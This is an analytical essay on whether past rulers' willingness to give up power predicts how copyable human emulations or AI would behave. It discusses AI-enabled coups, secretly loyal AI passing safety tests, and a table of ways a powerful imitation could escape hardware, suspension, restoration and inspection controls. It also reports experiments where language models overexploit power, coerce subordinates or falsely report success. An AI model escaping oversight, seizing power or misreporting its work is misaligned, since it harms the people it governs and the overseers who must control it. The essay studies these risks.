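|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 3 | 41% | 56% |
| 5 | 23% | 51% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% |

The two assumptions give different results only when the same person chooses repeatedly. If ten presidents chosen at random each face one term limit, the chance that all ten comply is about 5% under either assumption.

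We would ideally tell the two assumptions apart by looking at presidents who complied once and then reached another limit. We would expect 74% to comply again if all presidents are alike, and 83% if half of all presidents would never try to stay. We would need about 175 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which is nearly the number of presidents worldwide who reached a limit between 2000 and 2018. But most presidents who comply never return to office, and Bachelet and Piñera are two of the few exceptions.

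Presidents who evade one term limit are more likely to face another, but their later choices are hard to interpret. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to evade limits three times, while Sam Nujoma of Namibia and Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi each got one extra term and then left. A president who has already defeated a term limit may have more control over the courts and legislature than he had the first time, so he may try again because it has become easier rather than because he is the kind of person who always tries.

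The presidents who never try may not be a distinct kind of person either. Very few presidents in the strongest democracies seem to have tried to stay in office, while about half of those elsewhere did. This resembles the mixture in the second assumption, but differences between their positions could explain all of it. Someone who would comply ten times under independent courts might not comply once those courts were gone.

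Both assumptions also require that a person's chance of trying to stay in power not change over time. Museveni condemned leaders who overstay when he first took power, but he abolished his own term limit 19 years later. If long periods in power generally change people in this way, even the 50% estimate is too high for ten consecutive choices.

### What a base rate would have to specify

A defensible base rate would have to specify the position, who could overrule its holder, and how people came to hold it. It would also have to define the outcome, since the percentages of rulers who wanted to stay, tried to stay and stayed can differ greatly. The period would need to be stated, whether a single term or a whole career. Researchers would have to explain how they treated rulers who died, fell early or were still in office, and whether the rate applies to one person choosing repeatedly or to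 many people choosing once.

The figure of about half for presidents outside the strongest democracies is fairly close to a base rate. It is a usable starting estimate for another president in a similar position who faces the choice for the first time.

We would most like to know how often people give up great power when they could safely have kept it, but nobody can calculate that rate from these records. Sulla, Diocletian and Senghor are fairly clear examples of people who did, but there is no list of everyone who had the same opportunity. The closest large group is probably the modern dictators who lasted at least twenty years, and probably far fewer than a third of them left by choice. Many of them had good reason to fear retirement, so people who could leave safely might give up power more often, but we can't tell from these cases how much more often.

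## Which limits would still bind a human imitation that can be copied

About five in six modern dictators lost power because they died or were forced out. A human imitation that can be copied, stored and restored as software could escape many of the limits that ended their rule. It might therefore rule for much longer than the person it imitates, even if it were just as willing to give up power.

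Suppose, for illustration, that in any year a dictator has a 10% chance of losing power by force, a 2% chance of dying in office and a 1% chance of retiring.

| What can still end the rule | Chance that it ends in a given year | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| Force, death or retirement | 13% | About 8 years |
| Force or retirement | 11% | About 9 years |
| Death or retirement | 3% | About 33 years |
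| Retirement only | 1% | 100 years |

The dictator's character is the same in every row. Removing death alone makes little difference to his average time in power, because someone usually overthrows him first. But if nobody can overthrow him, removing death triples that average.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that fits the second row. The analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. This is reassuring only as long as the other limits still work.

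### Death and succession

If an accident destroys the computer running an imitation, its operators can restart it from a backup. If they keep copies at three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of accidental destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. This calculation doesn't cover sabotage or war, because an enemy who knew the locations could attack all three at once. Forethought concludes that with enough copies, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

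Ageing also gives rulers a reason to leave. Washington cited age and weariness in his Farewell Address, and Diocletian resigned after a serious illness. If operators restarted an imitation of Washington from the same 1789 saved state every year, it would never age from the 57-year-old who had agreed to serve into the tired 64-year-old who wanted to go home. An emulation that ran without restarts might still get tired of ruling, but its operators could restore an earlier version. The 1% chance of retirement in the table may therefore be too high for software.

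A ruler that could be copied would not need an heir, because an identical copy could take over if the running version failed. Officials would have no heir to gather around, so the ruler would avoid the danger that Nazarbayev and Ahidjo ran into when they chose successors. But without succession, one of the main ways bad policies end would also disappear. Forethought's lock-in paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures.

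An imitation that resigned in favour of its own copy would not have given up power in any useful sense. People could require that an imitation of someone else take over, but they would need a way to enforce that rule.

### Officials, soldiers and crowds

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the need for human cooperation has been a crucial safeguard against seizures of power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy running. This spreads some power through society, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems could do all of this work, a person who controlled them would not need anyone else's agreement.

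A head of state could gain this kind of control by openly demanding AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, and each generation could then pass it on to the next. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The army would not have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Afterwards the new ruler could replace his human allies with AI, so they could no longer threaten to remove him.

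Forethought worries mainly about human leaders, but an imitation could supply much of the workforce by copying itself. In selectorate theory's terms, its winning coalition, the supporters it needs to stay in power, might shrink to the people who keep the computers running. Apart from their pay, its main costs would be electricity and repairs.

None of this is possible yet. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning, and robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought also expects pressure on developers to make military AI obey the law. It worries that a system trained to obey both the law and the head of state may have no clear rule for when they conflict, especially if an army deploys it in a hurry.

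Developers could train AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A machine that did this reliably might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But conscripts can refuse without being designed to, and a ruler can't remove that ability by editing them.

Popular uprisings would be harder too. Several attempts to evade term limits failed because people who opposed the ruler found out how many others agreed with them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a hypothetical state with one emulated official or police officer for every other resident. With that many observers, opponents might never find out how many others shared their view.

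Foreign enemies might also be less of a limit. Shulman gives the example of a country that could destroy another in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That prospect would normally deter an attack. It might not deter a population of emulations that did not mind deletion, because they could replace their losses from backups once they had new hardware. Foreign states with their own AI could still be a serious limit, unless one of them gained a decisive lead.

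### Loyal copies and rival copies

Insiders removed more modern dictators than any other group did. If copies of the ruler held all the important posts, the danger from insiders would depend on how far the copies shared the ruler's aims.

Shulman thinks copies of a human imitation could be extremely loyal. Every copy from one saved state starts with the same motives. Before using that state, the operators could question copies of it, put them in staged situations and examine the software directly. They could then make billions of copies to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so it would have little time to change its mind. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He points out that it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent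 tyranny.

This plan needs people who accept that they will be deleted. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But as he notes, the question covered only a single replacement and didn't address whether a copy should care what happens to its siblings. Someone could also accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Still, an ordinary person might agree to the plan before the copying and feel differently on waking up as the copy with an hour left before deletion.

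The economist Robin Hanson expects loyalty to be harder to maintain. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that people share values much more closely in a team than in a nation, and that a similar pattern appears in nature. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Their values may change along with their skills, and detecting those changes could take a lot of resources. If the operators allow only short-lived copies, they will lose much of the innovation that comes from long experience. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

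Some of Hanson's objections seem weaker for a ruler than for a business, since rulers often accept great losses to secure loyalty, as Stalin did when he purged his commanders. A palace guard doesn't need to innovate and could start every shift from the same saved state. Resetting would work less well for a provincial governor, because it would erase what he had learned about the province.

Forethought's lock-in paper suggests that copies with less experience could supervise the ones that need long memories. These supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block catastrophic ones. Several copies with slightly different backgrounds could also vote on difficult questions, which would cancel out random changes in their values. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though the paper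 can't rule out every source.

Identical values don't guarantee loyalty either. A reader commenting on Hanson's post argues that emulations that all put the individual first would not make much of a superorganism. Two copies of Napoleon might share the same values, yet each want to be emperor. Insider coups would therefore be most likely among copies of ambitious people, where a successful coup would replace one ambitious ruler with another.

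Copies of a modest person might all agree when they should not. Suppose a ruler wants to cancel an election and gives ten officials a misleading account of an emergency, which each has a 30% chance of believing. If the officials are different people who judge independently, the chance that all ten believe it is about one in 170,000. If they are fresh copies of one person with the same briefing, the chance may be close to 30%. Human officials also influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller. But a ruler with copies for officials still loses much of the benefit of having colleagues, even if every copy is honest.

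### Emulating many different people

One way to preserve that benefit is to emulate many people instead of one. In an online debate in 2025, an advocate of this approach proposed emulating more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be dangerous, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

A critic replied that people might run many emulations on private servers and do anything they liked to the emulations without anyone noticing. A democratic government might try to prevent this, but the critic thought democracies are stable partly because their citizens could overthrow the government. Emulations on somebody else's server could not revolt, so over time the government would pay more attention to those who could influence it. The advocate found this too speculative, and expected people to put enormous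 effort into planning as the technology came closer. He also hoped the first emulations would help shape the laws.

Leopold's Congo is a good precedent for the critic's worry, because its people had no say in whether he stayed in power. The advocate's system might work among emulations that have their own secure hardware and roughly equal power, but it would do little for an emulation whose owner could pause it whenever it complained.

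The order in which people became emulations would also matter. Another critic asked why the first group would emulate everyone else once it had gained power. The advocate admitted he could not guarantee a place for himself, but said if he were in the first group, he would probably try to bring in many others rather than rule alone. He may well be sincere, as Museveni may have been in 1986, but the first group would have to keep its promise after it had become much harder to challenge.

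### Limits that only software has

Unlike a human ruler, an imitation also needs computers, electricity and replacement parts to keep running, so anyone who controls these has some control over it. This could be a strong limit at first. But Forethought's coup report expects rising costs to leave frontier AI in the hands of fewer organisations, so the owners might be a very small group. The imitation could keep them satisfied with private rewards, as any ruler with a small winning coalition can. Alternatively, the owners could give the imitation its orders, and there might be no one to restrain them.

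Operators could suspend an imitation without killing it, which is gentler than prison or exile and can be reversed if they made a mistake. An imitation that trusted its operators to restart it later would have less reason to cling to power. But the operators would have to stop every copy, including any they did not know about. They might also hesitate if the imitation was running the police and the power grid, because interrupting them could be dangerous. Human rulers have also claimed to be indispensable, but the claim would be more convincing for software that really did most of the work of governing.

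People could restore an imitation to the way it was before it ruled. If Museveni had been software, Ugandans could have replaced the president of 2005 with the version from 1986, who had condemned leaders for overstaying in power. This would help if years in power had changed his values, but much less if he had only lacked the opportunity before, because the restored version would have the same army and obedient parliament. It would also lack everything he had learned since 1986, including from his mistakes.

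Shulman's safeguard against ideological drift, restoring emulations from saved versions, could also make a tyranny worse. If emulated soldiers began to doubt whether they should be imprisoning so many people, a ruler who controlled the saved versions could erase those doubts by restoring the soldiers as they were a month earlier.

Inspection might be the most valuable of these limits, since nobody could examine the thoughts of Cromwell or Bolívar. Leopold had most of the Congo's archives burned, but an imitation's operators could keep a complete record of what it saw, did and computed. They could also offer a copy absolute power in a staged crisis and watch what it did. However, a recording of every simulated neuron would not directly show the copy's intentions, and a clever copy might realise that the crisis was a test. Forethought warns that secretly loyal AI systems could deliberately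 pass safety tests, and that auditors with weaker AI might fail to catch them.

### A fixed running time for each copy

The operators could also give each copy a fixed running time. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a future society of emulations, Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that exist for one short task, and whole teams to be copied together. A copy appointed for a single emergency, with assistants that stopped running when it did, would closely resemble a Roman dictator with his master of the horse.

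The Roman comparison is less reassuring about giving up power. A Roman who resigned went home with a better reputation and could hold office again. If the operators delete a copy at the end of its task, it gains nothing for itself by finishing on time, and it has a stronger reason to resist than any Roman had. Storing the copy and running it again later, without its authority, would be closer to the Roman arrangement and probably safer. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson suggests that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created. This may make the arrangement fairer, but an emulation could still break its promise to leave.

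It would also matter how the term is measured. Forethought's coup report suggests that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At a month per day, a six-month term would feel like about fifteen years to the copy, long enough for it to decide that nobody else could do the job. Limiting total computation instead would avoid this problem, but the copy might use up its allowance before an emergency that moved at human speed was over.

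Limiting how long each copy can rule doesn't necessarily limit the ruler. If a new copy of the same person takes over whenever a term ends, that person stays in power even though every copy leaves on time. A useful limit would have to apply to all the successive copies together.

### Who would control these limits

| Limit | Who could use it at first | How a powerful imitation might escape it |
|---|---|---|
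| Hardware | Owners of the data centres and power supply | Buy or seize other machines |
| Suspension | Operators | Run hidden copies, or make essential services depend on it |
| Restoration | Whoever keeps the saved versions | Destroy the old versions, or take charge of them |
| Inspection | Auditors with access to the records | Restrict their access, or choose the auditors |
| Fixed running time | Whoever starts and stops the copies | Extend the term in an emergency |

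All of these limits require someone outside the imitation's command who is able and willing to use them. Early Roman dictators faced magistrates who stayed in office and a Senate that controlled the treasury. An imitation with authority over the police could arrest its operators, but it might not need to. It could ask for one more data centre, citing earthquake risk, and then for fewer inspections, citing spies. Each request might be reasonable, but the operators, like Svolik's generals, could find out too late how much they have given away.

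Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially. Some, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight, are beyond any one person's power to remove. Others would be harder to remove if they imposed little burden and people understood why they were there. Leaders might also not seriously consider taking power unless they saw a clear opportunity. Uribe's acceptance of the court ruling in Colombia gives this some support. Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

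Several imitations could limit one another, as in Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties. Rival governments would form joint inspection teams with one member for each government, each a copy of a different person. Every member could see the same information and warn the outside world independently. Their other messages would be short and public, to make secret codes difficult. Operators would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier state so that they could not take secrets back to their governments.

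If the same method were applied to rulers, each imitation's rivals would control its backups, hardware and running time. They would limit it much as armed and suspicious colleagues limited many human rulers. This arrangement would have to be in place before any one imitation became much stronger than the others, and it would fail if the rivals decided to share power among themselves and exclude everyone else.

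## Whether the record is evidence about human imitations

The historical record is about people, while a human imitation would be software. Some researchers expect a faithful copy of a person to use power as badly as people have. Others think the copy's faithfulness is the best reason to build it.

### Four views of emulated people

An online essay about "uploads" (emulated people) applies the record to them directly. Its writer argues that an emulation would have ordinary human desires, and that humans mostly look after themselves, which is why societies need police and locks. The writer thinks hardly any autocrats have reliably wanted what was good for their citizens, and would not trust even the best person's emulation with superhuman abilities unless a more capable, selfless AI could police it.

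The writer briefly concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. The claim that dictators basically never retire is also exaggerated, since three of the 37 African founders retired.

One less pessimistic critic in the 2025 debate about emulating many people thinks that emulating a few carefully selected people might be acceptable. But this critic finds the idea frightening because power corrupts and an emulation might eventually control the resources of whole stars or galaxies. The critic would prefer to pause AI for decades and solve some basic philosophical problems first.

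The advocate in the same debate sees emulation as a sound way to make a powerful AI safe. He thinks a scanned copy of his brain, run at high speed, would still care about his family and about preventing human extinction, and would not scheme against him. He concludes that at least some people could have an agent much more capable than themselves that shared their aims. He doubts that anything except an emulation could do this equally well, because a person's values may be about as complicated as their mind.

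The advocate and the essay's writer disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by alignment. To the writer, it means that an emulation would serve other people, while to the advocate it means that the emulation would serve the person it copies. An emulation of Napoleon might be completely loyal to Napoleon and still be terrible for everyone else. History is relevant mainly to alignment in the writer's sense, since it records how rulers treated other people.

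In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would be fine with giving either of two researchers in his field "the keys to the universe" and would expect to get them back. One was Carl Shulman, who described the emulated superorganisms. A researcher who showed the remark to many people reports that some found it obvious and others naive. He suggests that anyone who knew how to make virtual humans could probably make them without envy or a drive for status, which should help somewhat.

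A virtual human without envy would no longer be a faithful imitation, so neither Napoleon's bad example nor Washington's good one would apply to it directly. Removing the drive for status might also do harm, because it would remove the wish for honour that gave Roman dictators and Washington a reason to give up power. The researcher worries that human social emotions may be so connected that removing the bad ones would damage the rest.

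Another participant in that discussion objected that people are kind mainly to those who resemble them, citing how we treat farm animals. An AI with human social instincts might then be kind only to similar AIs. The researcher doubts that similarity is the cause, since people also love elephants, and he thinks designers could choose what triggers an AI's compassion. The way Washington and Leopold treated people they saw as outsiders gives the objection some support.

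### Human takeover and AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that does so itself. Davidson expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. He reasons that evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness, while developers train AI to be honest and kind. He admits that this advantage may shrink, because developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness.

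Most people and most AI systems would not take over the world, so Davidson compares only those that would. An AI that takes over has evidently not learned to defer to humans, and its other values may have gone wrong too. A human who takes over is more likely than average to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Davidson leans towards thinking that the human would be worse, partly because humans can be vengeful or sadistic.

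Suppose that 1% of people are ruthless. Half of the ruthless people would seize total power if they could, and so would 1% of everyone else. In a population of 10,000, that makes 50 ruthless people and 99 others who would seize it. About a third of the people who would seize power are therefore ruthless, compared with 1% of the population.

A human imitation would not have to pass this filter. If designers copied a person at random and gave the copy authority, it would have a 1% chance of being ruthless. But if many imitations existed and one seized power, the chance that it was ruthless would again be about a third. Davidson's pessimism about humans therefore applies much more to an imitation that takes power than to one that people appoint.

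Davidson also gives a reason for hope, which is that people with dark triad traits often behave badly as a means to something else, and would have less to gain by it if they already ruled a world of abundance. This may be true of rulers who are cruel out of fear. It is less convincing for rulers with dangerous beliefs, such as Mao, who began the Great Leap Forward when his colleagues could do little to stop him.

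A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raises a serious objection to relying on history. The commenter points out that no human has ever had total power, so we have no good evidence of what people would do with it. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and the commenter finds it plausible that he would have killed most of humanity if he hadn't needed it. Another commenter replies that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even if the desire is only for everyone to cower in fear, so a human ruler would want to keep people alive. The first commenter thinks AI companions could satisfy those desires instead. The historical record can't settle this argument, because every ruler in it needed other people.

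### The same person in a different position

A faithful imitation would copy a person's dispositions, meaning what the person would do in each possible situation, but not the situations the person faced. Historians know how Bolívar acted when he had to deal with a congress, rivals and illness, but not how he would have acted without them. Some of these limits may not apply to an imitation of him, so it could copy his dispositions perfectly and still behave quite differently from how he did.

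Evidence of abuse carries over to imitations better than evidence of restraint. A president who tried to stay despite hostile judges would probably have tried without them, but one who left because the judges would have stopped him might have stayed if there had been none. The main exception is a ruler who stayed because he feared prison or death, since an imitation that could retire safely might be happy to leave.

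Designers could also choose a different kind of person. Most rulers wanted to rule, but a laboratory could copy a retired nurse who had never sought office, or choose someone by lot. This is probably the best reason to expect imitations to do better than the record suggests. However, someone has to choose, and the head of an AI company might choose himself. When the advocate of emulation suggested choosing the first people for their philosophical competence, the critic replied that many people would object to being represented by such a group. Philosophers are much more likely than other people to be atheists, for example.

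Power could corrupt an imitation even if its policy were frozen. A commenter on Davidson's article sees an advantage in appointing an AI whose mind stays fixed, because power could not corrupt it, but the frozen policy in *Just Imitate Humans?* would still respond to everything the imitation had seen so far. If ten years in office would have made the real person unwilling to leave, a faithful imitation should also become unwilling once its inputs include ten years in office, unless its designers regularly cleared those inputs.

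### Predicting how someone would use absolute power

The lack of evidence about total power is also a technical problem for a learned imitation. Its designers might have a person's letters, recorded conversations and decisions at work, but such records hardly ever show how the person behaved when nobody could stop them. The program therefore has to extrapolate from the situations in its data to a very different one.

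More data of the same kind may not help. Take two hypotheses about a careful accountant. One is that she is always honest, and the other is that she is honest whenever someone might find out. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if she is always honest ÷ probability of the evidence if she is honest only when someone might find out)

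If someone might have found out about each decision in her records, both hypotheses predict the records equally well. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so the odds don't change. A program that initially assigned an 80% probability to her always being honest would still assign 80% after ten thousand honest decisions. But the two hypotheses predict very different conduct once she controls the police.

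For a language model, the 80% would come mostly from other people's writing in its training data, including histories, biographies and novels about rulers. A learned imitation of the accountant might therefore use power partly as Napoleon or Livy's idealised Cincinnatus did, depending on which stories the model associated with someone like her. In that case, the historical record would directly influence the imitation, as would the record's legends and its bias towards famous people.

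Current models also have tendencies of their own that can fill the gaps. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) reports an attempt to predict individual members' votes from descriptions of them. The predictions had a centre-left bias, and when given invented debates, the models were less faithful to some members' positions than to others'. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), models also tend to be less averse to losses than humans and to give less weight to future rewards. Both traits could easily affect whether an imitated ruler clings to office.

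An imitator that could ask its human demonstrator for help, as in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem, would avoid some guesses. But unless the demonstrator held the power herself, she could only predict what she would do with it, and she might be wrong.

The advocate of emulation proposes training an imitator on recordings of a person's brain as well as their actions. The designers would gradually switch to recordings from longer before each choice, so that the program had to predict the choice instead of detecting one the person had already made. He regards extrapolation as a difficult but fairly ordinary problem in machine learning. Brain recordings might distinguish real honesty from fear of discovery, if the two work differently in the brain, but they would still come from someone who had never held absolute power.

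A whole-brain emulation would need to extrapolate less. But its designers could not compare how it behaved in power with how the original person would, and a small error in the emulation might matter only when it held power.

### Language models in positions of authority

Nobody can yet test a faithful imitation in power, but several researchers in 2026 gave language models authority in simulations. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that economists had run on people. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, each copy could take up to $30, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the original $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed.

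In some versions, one copy was a king. It moved last, saw what the others had taken, and could take everything that was left. A player received $1 for every $3 they took from the pool, and the four players split whatever remained equally. By taking another $3, the king gained $1 and lost 75 cents of its share, for a profit of 25 cents, while the other three players together lost $2.25.

| Model | Pool lasted 12 rounds with four equals | With a king | With a king who could lie about the size of the pool |
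|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only five runs, but the differences are large. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain them, because all six models did well on separate questions about whether to take everything at once or make the pool last. Even in the successful runs that Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, when there were no later rounds to save for.

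These models mostly failed as imitations of people. Borah finds that GPT-4o's kings came closest to human kings, while those of smaller models took three to four times as much. The comparison is rough because the people in the original experiment played only once. But the results support the commenters on Davidson's article who expected AI agents to behave less nicely when they had human-like opportunities. As with Leopold, the same character acted very differently in a position with fewer limits.

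Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had models play government institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament, under three simplified political systems. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 10% of runs contained a governance failure under the system with the most distributed authority, compared with 80% under one loosely based on the American federal government. They conclude that the structure of authority mattered more than the choice of model. That may be true, but the evidence comes mainly from two of the six models, because the other four failed in 70% to 100% of runs under every system. Another language model scored the runs, although it agreed substantially with human judges on a sample.

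A third experiment points the other way. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) made each model the manager of a subordinate AI that refused to do a task. Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely reported success, unlike the other companies' models. All the managers held the same position, so the difference must have come from the models, presumably from their training. Both character and position seem to matter for language models, as they do for people, but none of these experiments can measure how much each would matter for a faithful copy of a person.

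Behavior in one setting was also a poor guide to behavior in another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of its games with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in games without deadlines but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

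Models with less tempting powers behaved better. In *SysAdmin* (2026), models completed 2,800 administrative tasks on a computer system. An automated judge flagged 51 of the tasks (1.82%) for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. This is mildly reassuring about routine work, but a model maintaining a server has much less power than the ruler of a country.

None of these experiments had a model imitate a particular person whose conduct in power could be compared with the model's. The models also had no money, freedom or reputation at stake, and they may partly have been acting out familiar stories. In *Algorithmic Authority* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, models played guards and prisoners, as students had in the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment. The models' behaviour changed with their roles, but their training data probably included many accounts of what the students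 did. The experiments are therefore useful warnings about giving authority to language models, but only weak evidence about what a faithful copy of a decent person would do.

### How much weight to give each group of rulers

People who agree on the historical record can still make very different predictions about an imitation. Suppose they accept two reference classes. In the first, people had a short task and watchful colleagues, and 99% gave up power on time, roughly as in the early Roman Republic. In the second, 50% left without trying to stay, like presidents at their term limits outside the strongest democracies. Someone who gives the first class a weight of *w* would estimate the chance that the imitation gives up power as 0.99*w* + 0.50(1 − *w*).

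| Weight on the 99% group | Weight on the 50% group | Chance of giving up power | Chance of trying to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 54.9% | 45.1% |

Someone in the bottom row thinks an attempt to stay is nearly eight times as likely as someone in the top row does. Better historical evidence could widen their disagreement. If historians showed that the true figure for the presidents was 40%, the top estimate would fall by one point and the bottom one by nine.

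The weight on each group depends on how closely the imitation resembles its members in position and character. Putting most of the weight on the 99% group is reasonable if one expects designers to choose a modest person and keep control of the off switch, but not if one expects an ambitious founder to copy himself.

A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of its groups, so with only these two, no weighting could give an estimate below 50%, even for an imitation that no one could overrule. Adding the dictators who lasted at least twenty years would make lower estimates possible. If 20% of them left by choice, giving them 40% of the weight and each of the other groups 30% would produce an estimate of about 53%. Giving them 80% and each of the others 10% would produce about 31%.
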